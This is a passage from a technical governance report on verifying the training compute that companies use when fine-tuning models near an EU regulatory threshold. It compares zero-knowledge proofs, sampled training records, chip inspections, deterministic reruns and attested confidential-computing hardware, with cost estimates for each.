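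Checking VeriLoRA's proof for the 7-billion-parameter model took 2.23 seconds, about twice as long as running the training step. A verifier with access to the data and weights would do better to repeat the step, so VeriLoRA only makes sense when the data or weights have to stay secret. It also produces a separate set of proofs for each step and does not use recursion, so the verifier's work grows with the length of the run.

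Liao and colleagues apply LoRA to only one matrix in each layer, the attention value projection, and update it by plain gradient descent. Most developers adapt more matrices and use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every trainable weight. The paper's description of the backward pass also seems incomplete. It gives methods for matrix products, the activation function, the softmax and a few simpler operations, but none for the derivative of the softmax or the square root used to normalise each layer's inputs. Backpropagation to the lower layers requires both. The published code may handle them, but the paper alone does not show that every operation in a standard LoRA step has been proved.

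### The faster figures in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a preprint from October 2025, reports much better numbers, at 16.8 seconds per step for LoRA rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, with 2,048-token examples on a server with up to four 80 GB chips. Its design is also closer to what a compute claim would need. Before the run begins, the trainer publishes a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset and a hash of the training settings. Recursion then combines 10,000 step proofs into one in under nine minutes. The final proof is about 4 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

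These figures are hard to check because the preprint does not name the base model or give its size, leaves the choice of proof system open, and does not link to its code. Xia and colleagues list the model size as not reported in their comparison of such systems. A step of 31.2 seconds could be impressive for a model with 13 billion parameters but unremarkable for one with 100 million. It is also unclear how much text a step contains. The training setup uses batches of 64 examples. The proof takes 0.24 milliseconds per token if it covers the full batch, but 15 milliseconds per token if it covers one example.

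Some of the details that can be checked do not fit together:

- The main dataset has 200,000 examples, which makes 3,125 steps per epoch at a batch size of 64. The reported epoch has 10,000.
- The preprint describes proving time per trainable parameter as nearly constant across ranks. In its own results, the time is 12.2 seconds at rank 4 and 16.8 at rank 8, although rank 8 has twice as many parameters.
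- AdamW uses a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, here 10^−8. The default fixed-point format has 14 binary digits after the point, so the smallest number it can represent is about 6 × 10^−5. Unless the optimiser uses a finer format that the preprint does not mention, the constant becomes zero.

The proof's tolerance for rounding errors could undermine a compute claim altogether. The proof accepts each updated weight if it lies within a fixed distance of the correct value. That distance includes the error allowed in the softmax, which is 3 × 10^−3 by default. AdamW typically changes a weight by about the learning rate in each step, and a common learning rate for LoRA is around 10^−4. Taken literally, the rule would allow an error thirty times the size of the update being checked. A modifier could train an adapter for any length of time without reporting it, then move from the starting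 weights to the finished ones in a few hundred small jumps, each of which the verifier would accept as a training step.

The preprint is best read as a design for a complete system. Its timings should not be used as evidence of how long such proofs take until someone else reproduces them on a named model.

### Systems that prove something else

Several systems with similar names or aims do not count training steps. ZKLoRA, from 2025, is easily confused with the first version of VeriLoRA, which was called zkLoRA. It is meant for cases where one company owns a secret adapter and another runs the base model. According to Liao and colleagues, ZKLoRA proves that the adapter's weights were correctly applied in the model's forward pass. The base-model company learns that the adapter works with its model but nothing about how it was trained, including how long the training took.

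vTune, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, is for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and want to know that it did. The customer hides a few unusual examples in the training data, each pairing a trigger phrase with a fixed response, and later tests whether the model has learned them. If it has, the company almost certainly trained on the data. But the model learns the planted examples after seeing them a few times, and continues to pass however much further training it receives. The test therefore detects fine-tuning without measuring it.

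*zkLLMPoT* proves a finished model's score, not its training. It takes 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. One proof is enough for a fine-tuning run of any length, so the method takes far less computation than proving every step, but it can't show how much compute the run used.

### The cost of a proof near the threshold

The lowest limit that the Commission's rules set for a modifier is the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which applies when the original compute is unknown. For low-rank LoRA on a model with 13 billion parameters, the number of tokens at that limit is

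(3.3 × 10^22) / (4 × 1.3 × 10^10) ≈ 6.4 × 10^11

or 640 billion. Suppose that each VeriLoRA step covers one example of 2,048 tokens, which is generous given the doubts about its examples. The run then has about 313 million steps. At 249 seconds each, the proofs take 7.8 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,500 years on one A100.

The modifier could finish sooner than that by proving different steps on different chips at the same time, once it has the weights before and after each step. Ten thousand A100s would take about three months. The obstacle is cost, because the proofs would take about 22 million A100-hours, compared with about 62,000 for the training itself with the chips at 50 per cent of their peak speed. At an assumed price of $1 per A100-hour, the modifier would pay $62,000 for the training and $22 million for the proofs. If it had to make new commitments at every step, the bill would rise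 to about $70 million.

The table applies the same method to a small run and to the running example. The small run uses the 200,000 examples from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, all at full length. The model in the running example has 8 billion parameters. Liao and colleagues report no proving time for a model of that size, so the table uses the time for their 3-billion-parameter model as a lower limit.

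| Run | Tokens | FLOP | Training, A100-hours | Proofs, A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 examples, 13B model | 410 million | 2.1 × 10^19 | 39 | 14,000 |
| Fallback threshold, 13B model | 640 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 62,000 | 22 million |
| One-third threshold, 8B running example | 7.5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 440,000 | At least 124 million |

The companies whose compute figures are open to doubt could least afford the proofs. A company that fine-tunes a model on 200,000 examples could afford them, at around $14,000, but its run uses less than 1/1,500 of even the fallback threshold, so nobody has a reason to doubt that it complied. If anyone did, a cloud bill for 39 hours would be more persuasive and cost nothing to produce.

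These totals are rough. They would be four times as large if the examples had 512 tokens instead of 2,048. But a real run near the threshold would use large batches, which may take less work to prove per token. In measurements of low-rank fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues found that the work of opening the commitments to the frozen weights hardly changed as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens. A large batch would spread that fixed work over more text, although the work on intermediate values would still grow, and memory limits how much a chip can prove at once. Their 13-billion-parameter test failed on a chip with 40 GB of memory and needed one with 80 GB.

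The figures in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* would give a much lower total. If a proof at rank 16 covered a batch of 64 examples for a 13-billion-parameter model, a four-chip server would need about 170,000 chip-hours to prove the run at the fallback threshold, less than three times the chip-hours used for training. If each proof covered only one example, the total would be 11 million chip-hours. Neither total is much use for planning because the size of the model used in the preprint is unknown.

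Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, give a far more pessimistic estimate, putting the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 5 × 10^5. At that rate, the proofs for the run at the fallback threshold would take about 31 billion A100-hours. With VeriLoRA's times, the overhead in the example is about 350, or 1,100 if the commitments recur. These figures do not contradict each other, because Baker and colleagues considered frontier training, whereas VeriLoRA's methods are tailored to LoRA on much smaller models. A modifier near the threshold couldn't reasonably pay for proofs at any of these overheads.

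Xia and colleagues trace the overhead to a few causes. Chips have special circuits for multiplying 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, but many proof systems need numbers about 256 bits wide, and multiplying two of these takes many ordinary multiplications. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 TB of memory in total, and it fits on one chip only because it processes the layers one at a time. Much of that data then needs commitments, which also take a lot of computation.

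The cost of proofs may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues mention a company that claims, in a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed, to prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. That would be about twenty times faster per token than zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large, though on a newer chip. Proving training is harder than proving output, but a similar speedup would cut the cost of a proof at the fallback threshold from $22 million to about $1 million, which is still many times the cost of the training itself.

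Full fine-tuning would take more computation to prove than LoRA. The prover would have to commit to all the changed weights after every step, so it could no longer reuse old commitments, and it would have to prove the gradient of every large matrix. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does not claim that its system is ready for full fine-tuning, but the modifications that come closest to the threshold are likely to be full fine-tunes. Cursor updated all the weights of the model behind Composer 2, so neither system would cover that modification.

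The compute used to make the proofs should not count towards the threshold, since it changes no parameters and adds nothing to the model's capabilities. The Commission does not mention compute used for proofs. If it did count, it could push a modifier that used only 1 per cent of the original compute for fine-tuning above the threshold.

### A correct count of an incomplete record

If proving overhead were no obstacle, a sound step-by-step proof would largely meet the first condition for an upper bound, a correct count of the compute used in the recorded run. In reinforcement learning, the proof would still not cover the compute used for rollouts.

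The second condition is a complete record, and VeriLoRA has a weakness here. If the original model is public, the modifier can show that its commitment to the base weights matches the release. But every LoRA run also starts with a pair of thin matrices. Liao and colleagues specify that these are initially random, but the proof keeps them secret, so the verifier cannot tell random matrices from ones that the modifier has already trained for months.

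The modifier could remedy this with little extra computation by proving that one of the two LoRA matrices started at zero and deriving the other from a published random seed. LoRA runs normally start with one matrix set to zero, so that the product of the two is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* partly addresses the problem by making the hash of the starting weights public, but a hash helps only if the verifier knows what it should be.

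To show how much compute went into a synthetic training dataset, the modifier would have to prove every forward pass that produced it. At zkLLM's speed of about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, proving 640 billion generated tokens would take around 70 million A100-hours, three times as many as proving the training on them. Even then, the proof would not cover any discarded samples that the modifier did not disclose.

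## Committed training records checked by sampling

Proving every training step in zero knowledge takes far more computation than the training itself, with estimates ranging from several hundred times as much for LoRA to about 500,000 times for frontier training. Checking only a few steps takes much less computation. The modifier commits to its weights and intermediate results while it trains, and an auditor later checks randomly chosen parts of this record. Because the modifier cannot predict which parts the auditor will choose, any false entry could be caught.

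### How much a random sample reveals

The commitments usually use a Merkle tree. The modifier hashes each block of numbers, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the modifier to the whole table. To reveal one entry later, the modifier supplies the entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. For a table with a billion entries, this takes about 30 neighbouring hashes.

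The auditor draws a random seed before training starts, publishes a commitment to it, and reveals it only when the record is complete. The seed determines which entries the auditor checks, so a modifier who knew it earlier could put all its false entries among those that won't be checked.

Suppose that a fraction f of the entries are false and the auditor checks k of them at random. Each check misses the false entries with probability 1 − f, and all k checks miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of detection is therefore

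1 − (1 − f)^k

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use f = 1% and k = 4,605 as their default, which makes the chance of missing every false entry 0.99^4,605, or about 8 × 10^−21. They get 4,605 by aiming for a miss probability of 10^−20. For small f, the miss probability is roughly e^(−fk), so k has to be about ln(10^20)/f = 46.05/0.01. The required number of samples depends on the share of entries that are false, not on the size of the table. If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs 46,052 samples for the same assurance.

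Those samples are entries in one table of numbers, such as the result of one matrix multiplication. The auditor also has to choose which training steps to examine, and can check far fewer steps than entries. The table below assumes the auditor checks 1,000 steps from a record of 150,000.

| False steps in the record | Share of the record | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10% | Practically certain |
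| 1,500 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 150 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.7% |

A modifier can hide any amount of training in one false step. In the running example, it could train the original model for 1,125,000 steps without recording them, record the entire resulting change in the weights as one ordinary step, and then record another 150,000 steps honestly. The total would exceed the one-third threshold, but random sampling would almost certainly miss the false step. An auditor verifying a compute limit needs another way to find it.

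### Training transcripts and chip inspections

The idea of checking a limit on training by sampling records goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, who wanted governments to be able to verify rules on large training runs, including each other's. His proposal has three parts:

- At random moments, software built into each AI chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to storage and logs a hash of it.
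- The developer keeps a training transcript, consisting of the settings, the training data in order, and intermediate weights.
- Governments track who owns each chip, and inspectors examine a random sample of the chips.

For every hash of model weights logged on an inspected chip, the developer has to produce a training transcript that leads to those weights. A developer can omit a hidden run from its records, but the run still leaves hashes on the chips it used. The proposal therefore addresses the completeness of the records as well as their accuracy.

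The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the forbidden run relative to the owner's stock of chips. For a run the size of GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine 243 chips a year at a company with 1,000 chips and 24,300 at a company with 100,000. This assumes H100s and a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections a year would be enough at the company with 100,000 chips. The running example's threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly below GPT-3's total, so inspectors looking for hidden modifications would have to examine around a third of a 1,000-chip company's stock every year.

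Shavit expressly excludes small-scale training and the fine-tuning of existing models from his framework. But he identifies a trick that matters for modifiers, reporting one long run as several short ones that each start where the last one ended. He would prevent it by requiring every run to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short seed. A modifier has to start from an existing model instead, but the original model's published weights can serve the same purpose.

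He also wanted the scheme to withstand fake transcripts that took more compute to make than the real run, and left its design as an open problem.

### Testing which data the model has seen

Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, proposed practical tests for these transcripts. One makes it hard to invent a training history by working backwards from the finished weights. The developer hashes every example in the dataset, combines the hashes with a random number of its own, and uses the result as the seed for the order of the data. Changing a single bit in one example changes the whole order. A dishonest developer cannot design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it does not know what the weights will be when training reaches each example.

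Another test uses the fact that language models briefly remember what they have just read. Let L(d, W) be the error of a model with weights W on example d. The degree of memorisation is

M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − L(d, W)

and it tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. An auditor can compute M for a sample of the declared data and see whether the peaks fall where the transcript puts them. With 1 per cent of the data, the tests add about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training.

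Seeing the actual checkpoints can help an auditor find a single false step, because the auditor can look for suspicious places instead of relying on a random sample to include it. When Choi and colleagues joined two separate GPT-2 training runs into one transcript, the weights jumped visibly at the join, and the model after the join showed no memory of the data listed before it. They could smooth out the jump by inserting averages of the two sets of weights, but these artificial checkpoints showed no memorisation peaks.

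Extra data mixed into declared segments are harder to find. In another experiment, the researchers added 50 per cent more text from the same source to one segment of a GPT-2 run, or 5 per cent from a different source. The memorisation test detected neither. The weights moved unusually far in the affected segment, and retraining it from the declared data gave different results, which exposed the addition. If the developer adds data throughout the run, retraining a few random segments is enough to detect it. If half the segments contain additions, retraining ten has a 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least one. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, and that a developer might hide larger additions by secretly using a lower learning rate.

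The method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist until the model generates them. It also requires the developer to show the auditor its data and weights, though only on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### Why rerunning a step gives a different answer

Retraining a segment usually doesn't reproduce the recorded weights exactly, though in theory it should, because computers round after every addition and the result depends on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100.8 would round to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split it differently. The tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of training steps.

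An auditor can allow for this by accepting weights that are close enough, as proof-of-learning does, but a cheat can exploit any tolerance. If the two sides can reproduce each other's results bit for bit, the auditor needs no tolerance and can compare two hashes instead of billions of numbers.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to reproduce a training run exactly on a different type of GPU. The trainer and auditor both compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most of the differences between their results. Occasionally, their results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. Where this could happen, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The researchers exactly reproduced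 the training of an image network and the fine-tuning of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia GPU.

The auditor repeats the entire run and builds its own Merkle tree of checkpoints. If its root differs from the trainer's, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint where they disagree. A judge with little computing power then only has to rerun the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. The scheme also protects honest trainers from false accusations.

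*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute further. Two or more companies run the same training program. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step at which they diverge, then the first diverging operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one of the companies is honest.

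The software also makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. This slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30 per cent compared with standard software, but it slowed the training of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters by around 60 per cent. The method at least doubles the total computation, because two companies each have to do the work.

Committing to every step would also take too long with ordinary hashing. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimiser state of an 8-billion-parameter model on a desktop processor, while a thousand H100s in the running example would complete a training step every 0.4 seconds. Arun and colleagues therefore save only occasional checkpoints and rerun the relevant segment if there is a dispute. With 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, each company repeats less than 6 per cent of the run and stores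 a few hundred gigabytes of weights. With 100 checkpoints, it repeats about 1 per cent but stores a few terabytes.

An exact rerun of the whole record is strong evidence about whether a modifier stayed within a compute limit. If a second company starts from the original model's published weights, trains on the committed data and gets the modifier's final weights to the last bit, the recorded steps are sufficient to produce the model. A modifier that had secretly trained for longer would have to construct a shorter run that produces exactly the same billions of weights. Nobody has proved this impossible, but it seems infeasible in practice, especially if the seed fixes the order of the data. The main remaining doubt would be how much compute was used to generate the data. However, the rerun would cost about $270,000 near the threshold in the running example, even before accounting for the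 slower software, and the second company would see everything in the record.

### Committing to the run as it happens

The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, from June 2026, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The auditor checks small parts of the actual training computation without seeing the data or the weights, and the record includes a running total of the compute used. They designed it for the pre-training of very large models. It works as follows:

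1. **Commitment.** Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers a detailed specification of the training step, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the starting weights W0. It can add declared limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.
2. **Genesis proof.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from W0 and proves that it followed the specification. This ties the paperwork to a program that really runs.
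3. **Record.** At every step, the developer publishes Merkle roots of six tables of intermediate results for each layer of the model. A hash chain links the steps in order, so the developer cannot insert or remove one later.
4. **Network observation.** A device on the cables between the servers hashes the messages that they exchange. It is either a passive tap that the auditor installs or, with weaker guarantees, an attested network card.
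5. **Step proofs.** The auditor picks a step, a table and random entries within it. The developer reruns the relevant operations and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the published roots and the observed messages.

The network device is there because all the other evidence comes from the developer, who could otherwise produce a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

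The step proofs check the chips' floating-point arithmetic, whereas VeriLoRA's check a fixed-point version of it. To prove one entry of a matrix product, the developer opens the row and column that produced it, and the proof repeats the multiplications and additions in the declared order, including the rounding. This is possible only because the auditor samples entries. For a model with 405 billion parameters, proving 4,605 entries of each product instead of all of them reduces the estimated work of proving one full step by a factor of about 82,000.

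Proving a full training step would take around 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Most checks would cover only a single operation, and each would take about 20 seconds and cost about $12. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest combining about 10,000 of these small checks with a few hundred larger ones, at an estimated total cost of $326,000, or about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

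### The running counter

The declared compute limit works through a counter. After step t, the total is

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step

where F_step is the compute of one step, calculated from the committed specification. Each step proof also shows that F(t) does not exceed the declared maximum. A developer that reaches the maximum cannot produce a valid proof for the next step.

The standard protocol proves only sampled steps, so the counter cannot pass from one proof to the next. If every step takes the same amount of compute, F(t) can instead be calculated as t × F_step. In the running example, F_step is 1.92 × 10^17 FLOP, so a record of 150,000 steps represents 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP. This total is reliable only if the specification and the number of steps are reliable.

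In an appendix, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues go through the ways in which a developer could use more compute than it declares.

| What the developer hides | How the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Wider layers than declared | The committed starting weights have the wrong shape, so opening one fails |
| More layers than declared | The committed results and gradients do not fit together, and the servers exchange more data |
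| More training data than declared | Some steps use examples that are missing from the committed dataset |
| More training steps than declared | The network device counts more exchanges than the record has steps |

If a developer uses α times the declared data, a share 1/α of the training steps look normal, and Q random checks expose the hidden data with probability 1 − α^−Q. Seven checks are enough to catch a doubling of the data with 99 per cent probability, and 49 are enough to catch an extra 10 per cent of data with the same probability. By one estimate, checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 random full-step proofs.

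A modifier that fine-tunes a well-known open model has little chance of lying undetected about the model's width or depth. But it can exceed its limit without undeclared data by training on the declared dataset three times and reporting one pass. The check for hidden data would miss this. Unreported training steps are therefore the main risk, and the network device is the only safeguard against them in the table.

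The device counts only what passes through the cables it monitors. If the modifier runs the first 1,125,000 steps on another cluster and hides them behind one false step in the record, the count on the observed cluster still matches. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that their protocol catches a single well-placed false step with a probability of only about k/T, where k is the number of sampled steps and T is the length of the run. In the earlier example, this probability is 0.7 per cent. Their auditor receives only hashes, so unlike the auditor in the scheme by Choi and colleagues, it cannot detect a jump in the weights.

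Requiring the modifier to prove that the weights never move far in one step would help narrow this gap. Common optimisers rarely change a weight by much more than the learning rate, so the modifier could prove at every step that the changes to 100 randomly chosen weights are within a suitable limit. Based on the paper's estimates, this would take only about 13 GPU-hours for 150,000 steps, because each proof involves opening and comparing a few numbers. The modifier would then have to spread its jump over many false steps. If there were 300 of them, checking a sample of 1,000 steps would have about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one.

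### Estimates and missing pieces

None of this exists as a working system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, that the final proof would be about 200 KB, and that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Two months earlier, Ansari counted cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 governance mechanisms he reviewed.

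Only the overhead of making the computation repeatable comes from measurements of a full training step; the hashing overhead and the proving times are calculations. On a server with eight H100s, deterministic training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.6 per cent longer for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent longer for texts of 8,192. These figures are lower than those in *Verde* partly because they cover one type of chip, whereas Arun and colleagues made different types produce identical results. The test was much closer to a typical fine-tuning run than to training the 405-billion-parameter model, so the overhead estimate may be more reliable for modifiers than for the companies it was meant for. The estimate would be higher for long documents.

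Several kinds of training are outside the basic protocol:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The model decides during training which experts process each token, so the specification cannot fix the computation in advance.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The training data come from the model itself, and the proof would have to cover how it generated them.
- **Traffic inside a server.** The network device cannot see what chips in the same machine send each other.
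- **Training across several data centres.** Different companies may control the cables between them.

The researchers think they could add these extensions without redesigning the system. But Cursor built Composer 2, the clearest known case of a modification above the threshold, by applying reinforcement learning to a mixture-of-experts model. The protocol would not have covered Composer 2 because it supports neither reinforcement learning nor mixture-of-experts models.

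The paper also states that nobody has ever demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation in the backward pass, for a model with at least a million parameters. This seems to be wrong, because zkDL did so for networks with tens of millions of parameters and VeriLoRA for LoRA on models with up to 13 billion, and the paper describes both. In their detailed list of open problems, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make a narrower claim, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. This is plausible, since the earlier systems used fixed-point numbers and VeriLoRA calculated changes only for its small added matrices. It is also important for their plan, because they call this proof the riskiest item on their roadmap and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible.

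### Adapting the scheme to a modifier

The scheme would need few changes to work for the one-third threshold. W0 becomes the original model's published checkpoint. Anyone can download an open model, compute the Merkle root of its weights and compare it with the modifier's commitment. If the original weights are not public, the original provider has to publish the root. For LoRA, the commitment also has to fix the starting values of the small added matrices.

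The declared maximum becomes a third of the original compute, which is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP or 1.25 million steps in the running example. F_step has to follow the Commission's counting rules. Since the architecture is already known, the modifier can publish the specification so that anyone can check this calculation.

An exact count also lets the modifier safely use more compute. If the modifier's figure is exact and the original's could be off by 30 per cent, the safe limit rises from 18 per cent of the original's reported compute to 23 per cent (0.7/3). In the running example, the limit rises from 2.7 trillion tokens to 3.5 trillion.

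A company that updates its model continually, as Cursor does, would have to carry the counter over from one version to the next.

The auditor can only check a step if the modifier still has the weights from that step or can reproduce them exactly. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each set of 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, so keeping all 1.25 million sets would require 20 million GB. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest dividing the run into short windows. The auditor reveals a separate seed at the end of each window, and the modifier deletes the old weights once it has answered the questions about them. With windows of 100 steps, 1,600 GB would be enough.

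The modifier has to set all this up before it starts fine-tuning. The scheme cannot verify a model that was already fine-tuned without this setup, and a modifier may not know at the start that its project will come close to the threshold.

### Fine-tuning on a single server

A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one server with eight H100s, even for full fine-tuning. The chips then exchange all their data inside the server, so the network device has no traffic to observe. The auditor can still check the starting weights, the dataset and any step in the record, but it can no longer tell whether the modifier ran more steps than it recorded. Detecting such unrecorded steps was all that the network count added to checking a compute limit.

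A single server is slow, which limits the loss. A server with eight H100s would need almost two years to reach 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation, and nearly a year at its peak 16-bit speed. However, a modifier that does not know the original model's training compute could cross the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a little over three months at the same 50 per cent utilisation.

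Larger machines make the blind spot bigger. Nvidia sells racks in which 72 chips communicate over the same kind of internal connection. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, such a rack would reach the running example's threshold in about 78 days. A modifier could also train a separate copy of the model on each of forty ordinary servers and average the weights at the end. Together, the servers would reach the threshold in about 18 days, with almost no traffic between them until the last hour.

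When the auditor cannot count steps, it can still use the run's duration to set an upper limit on compute. The hash chain can include signed times for the start and end of the run, and eight H100s cannot perform more than about 6.8 × 10^20 FLOP a day in 16-bit arithmetic. A run that lasted two weeks on one such server therefore used at most 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the threshold, however many steps the modifier left out. This limit covers only that server, and the training record cannot show whether the modifier had others.

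## Attested hardware and the records of cloud services

Evidence about the machines a modifier used can come from the chips or from the cloud companies that rent them out. This evidence takes far less computation to produce than a zero-knowledge proof, but it does not prove that the training calculations were carried out as claimed.

### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets a verifier check over a network which program a distant computer is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and whoever administers it. The industry's name for running a complete workload this way is confidential computing. An attestation has five steps:

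1. **Device key.** The manufacturer places a secret signing key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. **Measurement.** When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program and its configuration. Changing one line of code changes the hash.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a fresh random number.
4. **Signed report.** The chip signs the measurement, the random number and any results that the program has added.
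5. **Check.** The verifier confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects.

The random number stops a dishonest operator from replaying the report of an earlier, honest run, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Training also uses GPUs, which have their own keys. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100. The processor gets a signed token from the GPU confirming that the GPU is in confidential mode, and includes the token in its own report.

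The measurement is useful only if the verifier knows what the program does. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that signs records of its own training runs and accepts only pre-approved workflows, because users who could run any code could falsify the records. It currently supports only simple classification and regression models. For compute figures, the natural solution would be a public fine-tuning program that auditors inspect once and then recognise by its hash.

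### An attested fine-tuning stage

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies attestation to training. Its program trains a model inside a protected environment, hashes the finished model, its architecture and the training data, and has the processor sign the hashes together. The signature shows that this program produced this model from these data.

They write that the system can attest any property that someone can express in Python, the usual language for training programs. A compute count needs only a few more lines. For one fine-tuning stage, the signed report could contain:

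- hashes of the weights before and after the stage;
- the number of training steps, and the number and length of the texts in each;
- whether the program trained all the weights or used LoRA, and at what rank;
- the number of tokens that the model generated during the stage, including discarded ones.

An auditor could compare the first hash with the original model's published weights and calculate the compute from the other entries.

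An attested program can count the tokens in reinforcement-learning rollouts or synthetic data as it generates them. This is a considerable advantage over zero-knowledge proofs, which would need enormous amounts of computation to cover the same work. With these counts, the modifier could report its compute with and without rollouts.

Reports for successive stages of a model's development can form a chain. In *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), each stage produces a signed record that includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. A public log stores these records so that any alteration can be detected. A verifier can follow the chain back to the original model and add up the compute of every stage. If a stage is omitted, the weights it produced have no record of where they came from.

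Some older GPUs have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a workaround, designed to prove that training protected people's privacy. A protected program on the main processor holds the weights and makes every update, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations. The program repeats a random sample of those calculations to catch errors. Because it makes every update, it can count the training steps without relying on the GPU. For a model with billions of parameters, however, moving data between the two processors and updating the weights on the main one could slow training a great deal.

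### How much confidential computing slows training

Attestation itself adds little computing time. Duddu and colleagues found that hashing and signing added at most 0.32 per cent to a training run, and 0.01 per cent or less on their larger datasets. They trained models of between 12,000 and 15 million parameters on a processor without a GPU, and their comparison excludes any slowdown from the protected environment. Using a processor and an H100, Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations on language models. They state that they aimed for low overhead relative to confidential computing on the same equipment, so any slowdown from confidential mode is probably additional.

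Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how confidential mode affects performance on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. They changed only whether the mode was on or off.

| Model | Normal step | Confidential step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
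| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown entirely to encrypting the data that the chips exchange. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) likewise found that matrix multiplication on a B300 chip ran at practically the same speed in confidential mode, and that the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. It tested only the running of finished models. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an evident interest in reporting a small slowdown, but the similar finding in *The Serialized Bridge* makes their explanation more credible.

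If both overheads applied in full, a run would take about 25 per cent longer. Near the threshold in the running example, this would add around $70,000 to a bill of $270,000. Zero-knowledge proofs of LoRA steps, by comparison, take hundreds of times as long as the training.

A run that large needs more than one server, because a server with eight B200s would take about 21 months to perform 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode. In that mode, GPUs in different servers cannot send data directly to each other over the network. The data must go through the main processors on a much slower encrypted path, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. They expect a new hardware standard to allow direct transfers, but it does not yet work on their equipment.

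Confidential mode also disables the detailed profiling tools that developers use to see what a GPU is doing, because they could leak protected data. A modifier would therefore find it harder to measure utilisation for the European Commission's hardware-based formula. An attested token count avoids the need to measure utilisation.

### When the modifier owns the machine

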